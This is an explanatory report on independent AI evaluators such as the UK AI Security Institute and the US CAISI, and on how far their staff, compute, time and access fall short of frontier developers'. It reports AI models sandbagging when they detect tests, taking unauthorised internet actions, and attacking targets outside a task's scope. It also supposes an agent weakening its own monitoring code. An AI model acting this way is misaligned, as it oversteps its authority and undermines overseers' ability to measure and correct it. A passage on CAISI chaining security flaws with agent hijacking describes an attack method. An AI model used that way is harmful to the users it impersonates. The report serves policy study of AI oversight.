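# Independent AI evaluators and the developers they assess: the gap in staff, compute, time and access

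## What evaluators do and how large the developers are

Independent AI evaluators are outside organisations that test AI models or review how the models' developers handle safety. Some are public bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Others are nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies what AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio, which studies what they can do in biology. Commercial firms have also begun to enter the field. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for laws on independent verification, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluators worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

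Frontier developers build the most capable general-purpose models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Developers also test their own models to decide whether to release them and with which safeguards. If a model is very good at hacking, the developer may train it to refuse hacking requests from the general public. If a model lies or does things nobody asked for, the developer may postpone the release. An outside evaluator can think of tests that the developer's staff missed, and has less to lose from a bad result. But evaluators have far fewer people and far less computing power than developers, usually work in a hurry, and see mostly what the developer chooses to show them. How much these limits matter depends on what the evaluation involves.

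### The steps of an evaluation

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a good example because OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes its outside testing in some detail.

An evaluator first needs access to the model, which only the developer can provide before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams secure access to early checkpoints, which are versions saved during training that may differ from the public release. Teams working on biology and hacking also received versions with fewer safeguards, since refusals to discuss viruses would hide how much a model can do with that knowledge. This step requires little money or staff, but it does require inside information, and the developer decides how much to share. Evaluators can also wait for the release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports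 from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families that anyone can download.

Evaluators then give the model tasks. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. SecureBio used its Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI also asked specialists to try biology scenarios of their own from start to finish, and to score how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. This work is labor-intensive. Someone who knows virology has to write the virology questions, and a time horizon means little unless somebody knows how long each task takes a human. Most of the work has to be done before evaluators get access to the model.

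Once the tasks are ready, the evaluator tries to get the model to perform as well as it can through better prompts, tools and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. A low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the tester did not try hard enough, and the only way to tell is to try harder. Elicitation mainly requires inference compute, the computing power used to run a model, which evaluators often count in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It also takes days, because an agent may work on a long task for many hours and the evaluator will want several runs.

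Afterwards someone reads the transcripts, the records of what the model did. A score alone can't show whether the model solved a task honestly, cheated, or failed because a tool broke. It also can't show sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose because it has detected a test. OpenAI gave several of its GPT-5 testers access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, on the grounds that some sandbagging and scheming might be visible nowhere else. So this step needs patient people and, again, access that only the developer can provide.

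The science is weakest in the step from transcripts to a judgement about risk. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results mean much outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, pointed out that results have more sources of variation each time the scope widens, from a model to a system to several agents working together. Models can also increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Mallen does see fairly strong signs that when current AI systems game a task, they are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal. A judgement about risk also depends on who will get access to the model and what they will use it for, and the developer knows far more about that than the evaluator does.

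The last step is publication. Developers usually summarise outside tests in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, and some evaluators publish a full report of their own. METR and Irregular, a security company, both did so for GPT-5. OpenAI reviews and approves such reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy before they are published.

Evaluators have to do all of this between getting access and the model's release. SecureBio agreed to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, in five business days but got four, so it narrowed its assessment, NPR reports. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. An evaluator with a fifth of that time has to drop some of the work, most likely elicitation and transcript reading, because evaluators can't finish those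 before they get access.

### Testing a model, reviewing a report, looking inside

Testing a model is the best-known form of outside assessment, but an evaluator can also review a report in which the developer presents its evidence and argues that the risk is acceptable. The evaluator checks the report's methods and reasoning.

OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download. It was concerned that a malicious user could train them further until they became dangerous in biology or hacking, so it tried this itself to estimate the worst case. It asked outside assessors to criticise the work rather than repeat it because, it said, few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such an experiment. Over several weeks the assessors received results and details of the method and sent back recommendations. OpenAI changed its training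 process in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. A review like this needs a few good people and almost no compute, but the reviewers can judge only what the developer shows them.

An embedded evaluator works within the developer's offices or systems for weeks or months, ideally with employee-level access, which means roughly the internal tools and documents that the developer's own risk staff can use. In September 2026 Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, the first in the field according to NPR. METR has proposed questions for this work, including what has gone wrong with AI agents inside the company, whether training might hide the evidence of worse behaviour, whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.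 Testing a finished model cannot answer these questions because they concern what happens inside the company. Embedded evaluation requires experienced staff for months at a time and a developer willing to give them access.

### Binding authority and autonomy decisions

In every arrangement so far, evaluators have only advised developers, who make the final decision. No evaluator has had binding authority, which is the legal power to permit, refuse or halt what a developer does. An outside body might one day hold that power over autonomy decisions, which let an AI system act with less human approval or monitoring than before.

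A developer might have AI agents write code for its own systems, with an engineer reading and approving each change before it takes effect. It might later drop that requirement and let agents put changes straight into the codebase, with a second model checking them and engineers looking at a sample. Work would go much faster, but an agent could also weaken the software that monitors it in a change that no person reads.

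Anthropic is close enough to this for the example to be realistic. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer now contributes over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing, and Claude does some of the reviewing too. *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (Financial Express) cites a company report that by August, agents directed by Anthropic's staff were working about six times as many hours as the staff, and 19 times as many in research. These figures don't show that Anthropic has given up human review, but if its engineers divided all the code among themselves to read, each would have over 45 times as much to read per day as in 2024. Anthropic has itself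 warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with agents (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

Suppose an evaluator finds that the second model in the example misses too many flaws. An evaluator with an advisory role can publish the finding and recommend that engineers keep approving every change, but the developer can ignore the recommendation. An evaluator with binding authority would have to agree before the agents could work unreviewed, and it could withdraw its agreement later.

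At present, each company decides whether to work with an outside evaluator. Anthropic has an unusual check on its management, in that a trust of financially disinterested trustees will generally elect and remove a majority of its directors, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but the trust is not an evaluator. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed an accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to the people who test them.

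### The size of the developers

Good figures on frontier developers were scarce until autumn 2026, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and had to file its accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Commission does not vouch for the figures, but Anthropic is legally answerable for them. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from announcements, the accounts of a British subsidiary and press reports citing unnamed people.

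Anthropic reported having about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up roughly 170% in a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The company also reported that 56% of its staff were technical, which would be about 3,000 people if that share still held in September. The best available figure for OpenAI is older and unconfirmed. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times in March 2026 that OpenAI had 4,500 staff and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Most of the new hires were to go into product development, engineering, research and sales.

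This comparison lacks the headcount of Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, and the size of the safety team at each of the three companies. The second omission matters more because an evaluator's direct counterparts are the developer's safety and risk staff. There must be well under 5,300 of them, so a ratio based on total headcount overstates the difference in people doing the same job. The ratio is less misleading about resources, since a safety team can borrow engineers, tools and compute from the rest of the company.

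The clearest evidence on developers' pay comes from the filed accounts of OpenAI's UK arm. According to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026), it employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each including share awards and other benefits. The average salary was about £794,000. The figures cover sales staff as well as researchers, and a few very large awards could have raised the average cost. OpenAI has since leased offices in King's Cross with room for 544 people, and the UK AI Security Institute also recruits in London.

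Anthropic's pay looks similar in scale. Its personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Even divided by the larger September headcount of 5,300, that is nearly $600,000 per person for six months. Most of the equity is not yet in the accounts. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports $23.7 billion in expense still to come from restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees earn over time, in most cases four years. Spread evenly over 5,300 people, that would be about $4.5 million each, though the real distribution is surely very uneven and some of the units went to people who are not employees. Evaluators that are public bodies or charities have no shares to offer.

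Revenue has grown faster than staff. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. That is roughly consistent with an August Reuters report, based on one unnamed source, that the annual rate had passed $65 billion. The company's revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. OpenAI's revenue may be similar to Anthropic's. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was running at nearly $70 billion a year, but OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it.

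Much of this money goes to compute. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of nearly $19 billion, compared with revenue of $33.2 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic also has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The payments run as far as 2045. About half the total falls due by 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which also mentions a further $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements without fixed dollar amounts. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is the most useful figure to compare with an evaluator's annual budget. It is about $194 million a day, and slightly more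 than Anthropic's current annual revenue.

Most of that capacity will go to training models and serving customers, not to safety tests. Anthropic employees' own use of Claude is a closer comparison with an evaluator's position. Rai reports that the value of this use, at customer prices, overtook the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding stock, in April 2026. Those costs averaged around $160 million a month in the first half of the year, after subtracting the $2.2 billion of stock compensation reported by NDTV Profit from total personnel expenses. By September, the value of internal use was more than 250 times its January level. Employees use Claude for automated evaluations and safety audits, among other things.

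OpenAI's planned compute spending is harder to determine. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) confirms that the company raised $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in February 2026, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Ingham mentions projections that OpenAI will burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, but these estimate cash losses across the whole business, not a compute budget, and OpenAI has not endorsed them. Google sells computing power to Anthropic, a rival it partly owns. Anthropic has committed about $114.5 billion to Google's cloud services, and Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah.

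## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable AI models for the British government and studies how to make them safer. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI claims in its job advertisements to be the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI. If that is right, its figures are a rough upper limit on what a public or nonprofit evaluator could do in 2026.

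### Budget and staff

AISI says it receives £66 million per financial year. That is small compared with the nearly £15.7 billion its department sought for 2025–26, more than half of which was for UKRI, the national research funder (DSIT, 2026).

The institute's annual budget of £66 million is about $89 million at an assumed exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound. If OpenAI's revenue is close to $70 billion a year, the company takes in about $8 million an hour and would match that budget in about 11 hours. An exchange rate of $1.30 or $1.40 would change this by less than half an hour. The comparison shows the relative size of the two organisations, but not how much OpenAI could afford to spend on safety, because revenue is not profit.

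AISI said it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, when it advertised for a new director in June 2026. A month earlier, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported roughly 100 employees, which probably counts only the technical staff. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, more than 26 times as many as AISI, and may have up to 30 times as many technical staff.

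Those 100 or so people have to cover every developer and many subjects. The institute gives seven research areas as examples, including cyberattacks, safeguards against misuse and AI's influence on people's views, and it has another team for chemical and biological risks. If the technical staff were spread evenly, each area would have about a dozen, and some of those staff work on solutions rather than tests.

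### Pay and recruitment

Most of the institute's offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, made up of a base salary and a technical allowance. The levels below come from AISI's August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The last column applies the advertised employer pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary.

| Level | Salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer pension |
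|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

Base salary stops rising at £74,605, so at the top level the allowance is nearly half of the pay. The job falls outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data specialists because it requires deep expertise in frontier AI. The allowance does not count towards the pension. If it did, the employer's contribution at Level 7 would be about £42,000, almost double the current amount.

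Salary and pension at the institute's Level 7 total about £167,000. OpenAI's UK arm spent about 14 times as much per employee in 2025, including shares, and its average salary alone was more than five times the institute's top salary. Management roles at the institute pay little better. The advertised pay range for the director, one of the organisation's two leaders, was £100,000 to £162,500.

The institute could not close this gap by reallocating its budget. If all 200 staff earned the Level 7 package, their pay would total about £33 million before payroll taxes, or half the £66 million budget. At the average cost of an OpenAI employee in the UK, the entire budget would pay for fewer than 30 people.

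Even so, the institute has recruited from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its job advertisements also mention former Anthropic staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower salaries, in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Part of the appeal is that researchers can work on unreleased models from several companies without pressure to ship a product. The institute's recruitment pages don't include the number of staff who have left for developers, so they don't show how well it retains people.

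Hiring speed is another difficulty. People in this field expect to go from application to starting work in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission makes sure government appointments are fair and open, which normally means an open competition. After the institute approached it in 2024, the commission let the institute appoint a small number of specialists without a competition, on conditions covering the type of role and the interviews. It later expanded the scheme.

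These exceptions are for fixed periods. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing on a 24-month temporary appointment, notified in April 2025. That appointment would end in spring 2027 unless the department can extend it, so the institute has to plan for losing some senior people just as they have learned the job.

Security rules also limit whom the institute can hire. In May 2026 it was advertising for model transparency researchers, a leader for its work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, and engineers for its chemical and biological team, including one to lead them. Only UK nationals could apply for the engineering posts, and they might need a level of vetting that typically requires about ten years' residence in the UK.

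### What priority access to compute means

AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public compute. This figure covers the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for AI research, and a programme to build an exascale machine, which could do a billion billion calculations a second. Isambard-AI, part of the resource, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025.

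The £1.5 billion is the value of machines and programmes that the institute shares with other researchers, not a budget it can spend. Priority could mean that the institute's jobs go to the front of the queue or that the operators reserve some capacity for it. AISI doesn't specify which in its description, or how much compute it uses. The full £1.5 billion, which is an upper limit on the institute's share, is about $2 billion, or a little over ten days of Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027.

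Public supercomputers are also of limited use for testing unreleased models. Developers generally keep the weights of their closed models (the numbers that make up a trained model) on their own servers. Evaluators send prompts to those servers, and the developer controls how many they can send and how fast. The institute's own machines matter more for experiments that involve training and for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without the developer's permission. In one comparison of hacking ability, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

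### Test results in 2026

The institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT. The Star reports that it found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested and got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. One successful attempt is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but measuring how capable a model is or how often it misbehaves takes many attempts, as the institute's work on hacking shows.

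In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a network in 3 of 10 attempts. This showed that the model could complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to measure how reliably it can do so. The usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

Between 25 and 28 July the institute carried out 122 runs and counted 19 actions on the internet that it had not authorised. They occurred in 10 of the runs, or about one in 12. If every run carries the same risk, a test of only ten runs would have about a 40% chance of finding none.

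On 28 September, after OpenAI had begun to roll out GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported a test result for the model. In a simulation with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of the task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute had tested a pre-release version, so OpenAI may have known about the problem before the public did.

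The last and hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, helped to review the network's security. The work took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The builders planted no route for the attacker to find, so each model had to work out its own way to its one objective, administrative control of the research part of the network.

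Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's figure of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra is probably the time of a single fast run.

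At these prices, running the models costs very little compared with building the test. A hundred runs at $168 each would cost $16,800, which is less than three months' salary for someone at the bottom of the institute's pay scale.

The test still had flaws after five months and expert help. A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The network had automated protection, but no human or AI was responding to the attack, and one of Windows' security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations rely on. Peter Haigh, the deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, called the result a significant step up, but said it didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

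The institute describes the findings as a minimum for what the models can do, since better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve their performance. That may well be true, but a real company with alert defenders may also be harder to attack than Zero Energy. The safeguards on both models were off, so the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with them.

It is more worrying for the institute that the models beat Zero Energy the first time it used the test. The success rate is already 100%, so the institute can't use it to show how much better the next OpenAI model is. It can still run weaker models from other companies on the network, as it plans to, and track how quickly and cheaply new models succeed. The result also came about three months after GPT-6 Astra's release began, too late to influence the decision to release it.

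### Voluntary access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that giving it this power would require legislation. The institute also can't block a release, but it can advise the developer, brief ministers and publish its findings.

Voluntary access has worked better than one might expect. Several developers let the institute test models before release, and its researchers contribute to reviews of safety cases, which are developers' structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A company may share more with an adviser than with a regulator that could use the information against it. But either the companies or their own government could end the arrangement.

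The institute's access to models can change quickly. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, and on 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that tests had resumed, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports. A 17-day gap could cover the entire period between an evaluator getting access to a model and the model's release. SecureBio had four business days for GPT-6 Astra.

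The government has discussed legislation but has not committed to any that would give the institute such powers. In August Narayan said he would consider regulation to require testing before deployment if it seemed likely to help, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In October he announced further plans and told developers not to release systems whose risks they can't control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The same month, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute offered to help write technical standards but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

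Two bills before Parliament deal with related problems. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centres, IT providers and essential services such as health and energy to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government wants to add provisions on serious AI incidents and near misses, but Polo pointed out that a reporting duty might apply only to the operators who suffer them, not to the AI companies.

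The other bill would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of seriously damaging national security by overriding or evading human authorities. It would also provide for monitoring and restricting the resources that could be used to build superintelligence. The nonprofit ControlAI drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

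At the start of December, access was still voluntary. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and called for an international agreement to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. For now, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactics, argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider requiring transparency from companies that operate there. This requirement would give the government some leverage, but a developer could launch elsewhere first, and the White House could again ask American companies to hold models back.

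A power over releases would also not cover developers' internal use of their models. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the automation of AI research in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia, they warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments could therefore learn what AI can do long after developers have begun to rely on it. Much of the letter's evidence came from the developers' own assessments. In response, the institute promised draft standards within weeks, but developers would be free to ignore them.

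## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement standards. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

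CAISI has far less money and fewer staff than the UK AI Security Institute, and both need developers' consent to test unreleased models. In 2026 the White House also removed one of CAISI's directors after four days, stopped the center from publishing its findings, and made major decisions about new models with little input from it.

### Budget and pay

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, and the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That amount would cover about 75 minutes of Anthropic's compute commitments for the year to September 2027.

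The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. IFP counts the $10 million appropriation for fiscal 2026 plus half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology, because CAISI received the loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The UK institute's £66 million is nearly six times IFP's figure and nearly nine times the appropriation alone. The loan covered only the period to September 2026, so unless Congress or the Commerce Department finds more money, CAISI will have about a third less in fiscal 2027 than in fiscal 2026.

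The administration's budget request for 2027 supports the $10 million figure. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper by House Science Committee staff for a July hearing, lists $17 million in new money for AI at NIST, made up of $16.053 million to expand CAISI and $947,000 in adjustments. It puts CAISI's total after the increase at $27 million, which implies a starting budget of $10 million if the adjustments also go to CAISI. NIST had $56 million for AI in fiscal 2026, so CAISI, which tests the most capable models, received less than a fifth of it.

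CAISI probably has dozens of staff. The UK institute has more than three times as many, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If the UK institute has about 200 people, CAISI would have fewer than 70. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and $10 million for 28, with nothing left for compute.

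The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, almost the same as the £145,000 that the UK institute advertises at its highest technical level (at $1.35 to the pound). The same pay may attract fewer people in the United States, where developers have their headquarters and compete hardest for staff. IFP argues that senior researchers and team leaders would need to be paid more than the federal limit, which NIST can exceed by using special hiring powers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty" instead of whole careers.

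Some experts have joined CAISI anyway, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Transformer reports that many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

### From testing agreements to the director's resignation

CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how OpenAI gave a small CAISI team early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf, so that the team could learn how the system worked. The team then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws.

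At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, which means tricking an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. This kind of work depends more on skill and cooperation than on a large budget.

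In 2026 CAISI also had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but its political position was worsening. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility towards the company was part of the reason. Chris Fall replaced him. In May the Commerce Department took the description of the three agreements off its website without explanation. Testing seems to have continued, according to two people who spoke to Transformer.

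On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They were also to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI had been testing OpenAI's models for hacking ability for more than a year, but the order gave the main jobs to other agencies.

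The order also called for a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly rules out using this system to require licences or advance approval for new models.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI. The centre had released an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro as recently as 1 May, but the administration now told it to stop publishing evaluations. On 26 June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

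Budd wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together, and didn't object to the NSA's new role. He argued that published findings help other researchers and AI companies, and pointed out that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same, which would justify withholding such details but is a weaker reason to withhold whole reports.

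Over the same summer, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI had only a minor part in these decisions. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But the outcome depended mainly on a struggle for influence among senior officials, advisers and business leaders.

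Fall resigned after three months in the job, PYMNTS reported on 20 July in *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The Commerce Department gave no reason. Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that the department named NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head and said it expected to announce a permanent one in the coming weeks. Morris also says that the White House left CAISI off the list of agencies in "Gold Eagle", its new clearinghouse for security flaws and for access to some advanced models.

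The resignation became public the same week OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing. By then, OpenAI had called for the centre to get more money and support, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

### Beside the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the United States in the lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously worked in financial regulation and federal prosecution, heads it. The other members Trump named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, according to KUNR's *Trump names national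 intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). None of them comes from CAISI or NIST. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, according to a summary of the report in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

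In November two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that this could politicise the centre's judgements, and that officials might soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more funding. The move could also give more weight to CAISI's tests, which had little effect on the decisions about Mythos and Fable. But while the centre's reports remain secret, the public can't check whether the White House has followed the centre's advice or changed it.

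On 8 November, more than three months after Fall left, the centre still had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing. CNA reports that it has a role in the government's framework for testing models before deployment, but the public work of Trump's AI task force has mostly been on other subjects. On 12 November the task force discussed national standards for reporting AI safety incidents, and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and other essential services to report attacks, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

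In early December the Force met the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim to convene an independent board committee by 31 January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will choose and pay the auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, told AP that this leaves the purpose of government testing unclear.

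### Proposals to enlarge the centre

In April, two months before it stopped CAISI from publishing, the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million in fiscal 2027. About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign systems, and $5 million to research and to publishing evaluations of frontier models. The money would also help fund 34 new AI posts at NIST.

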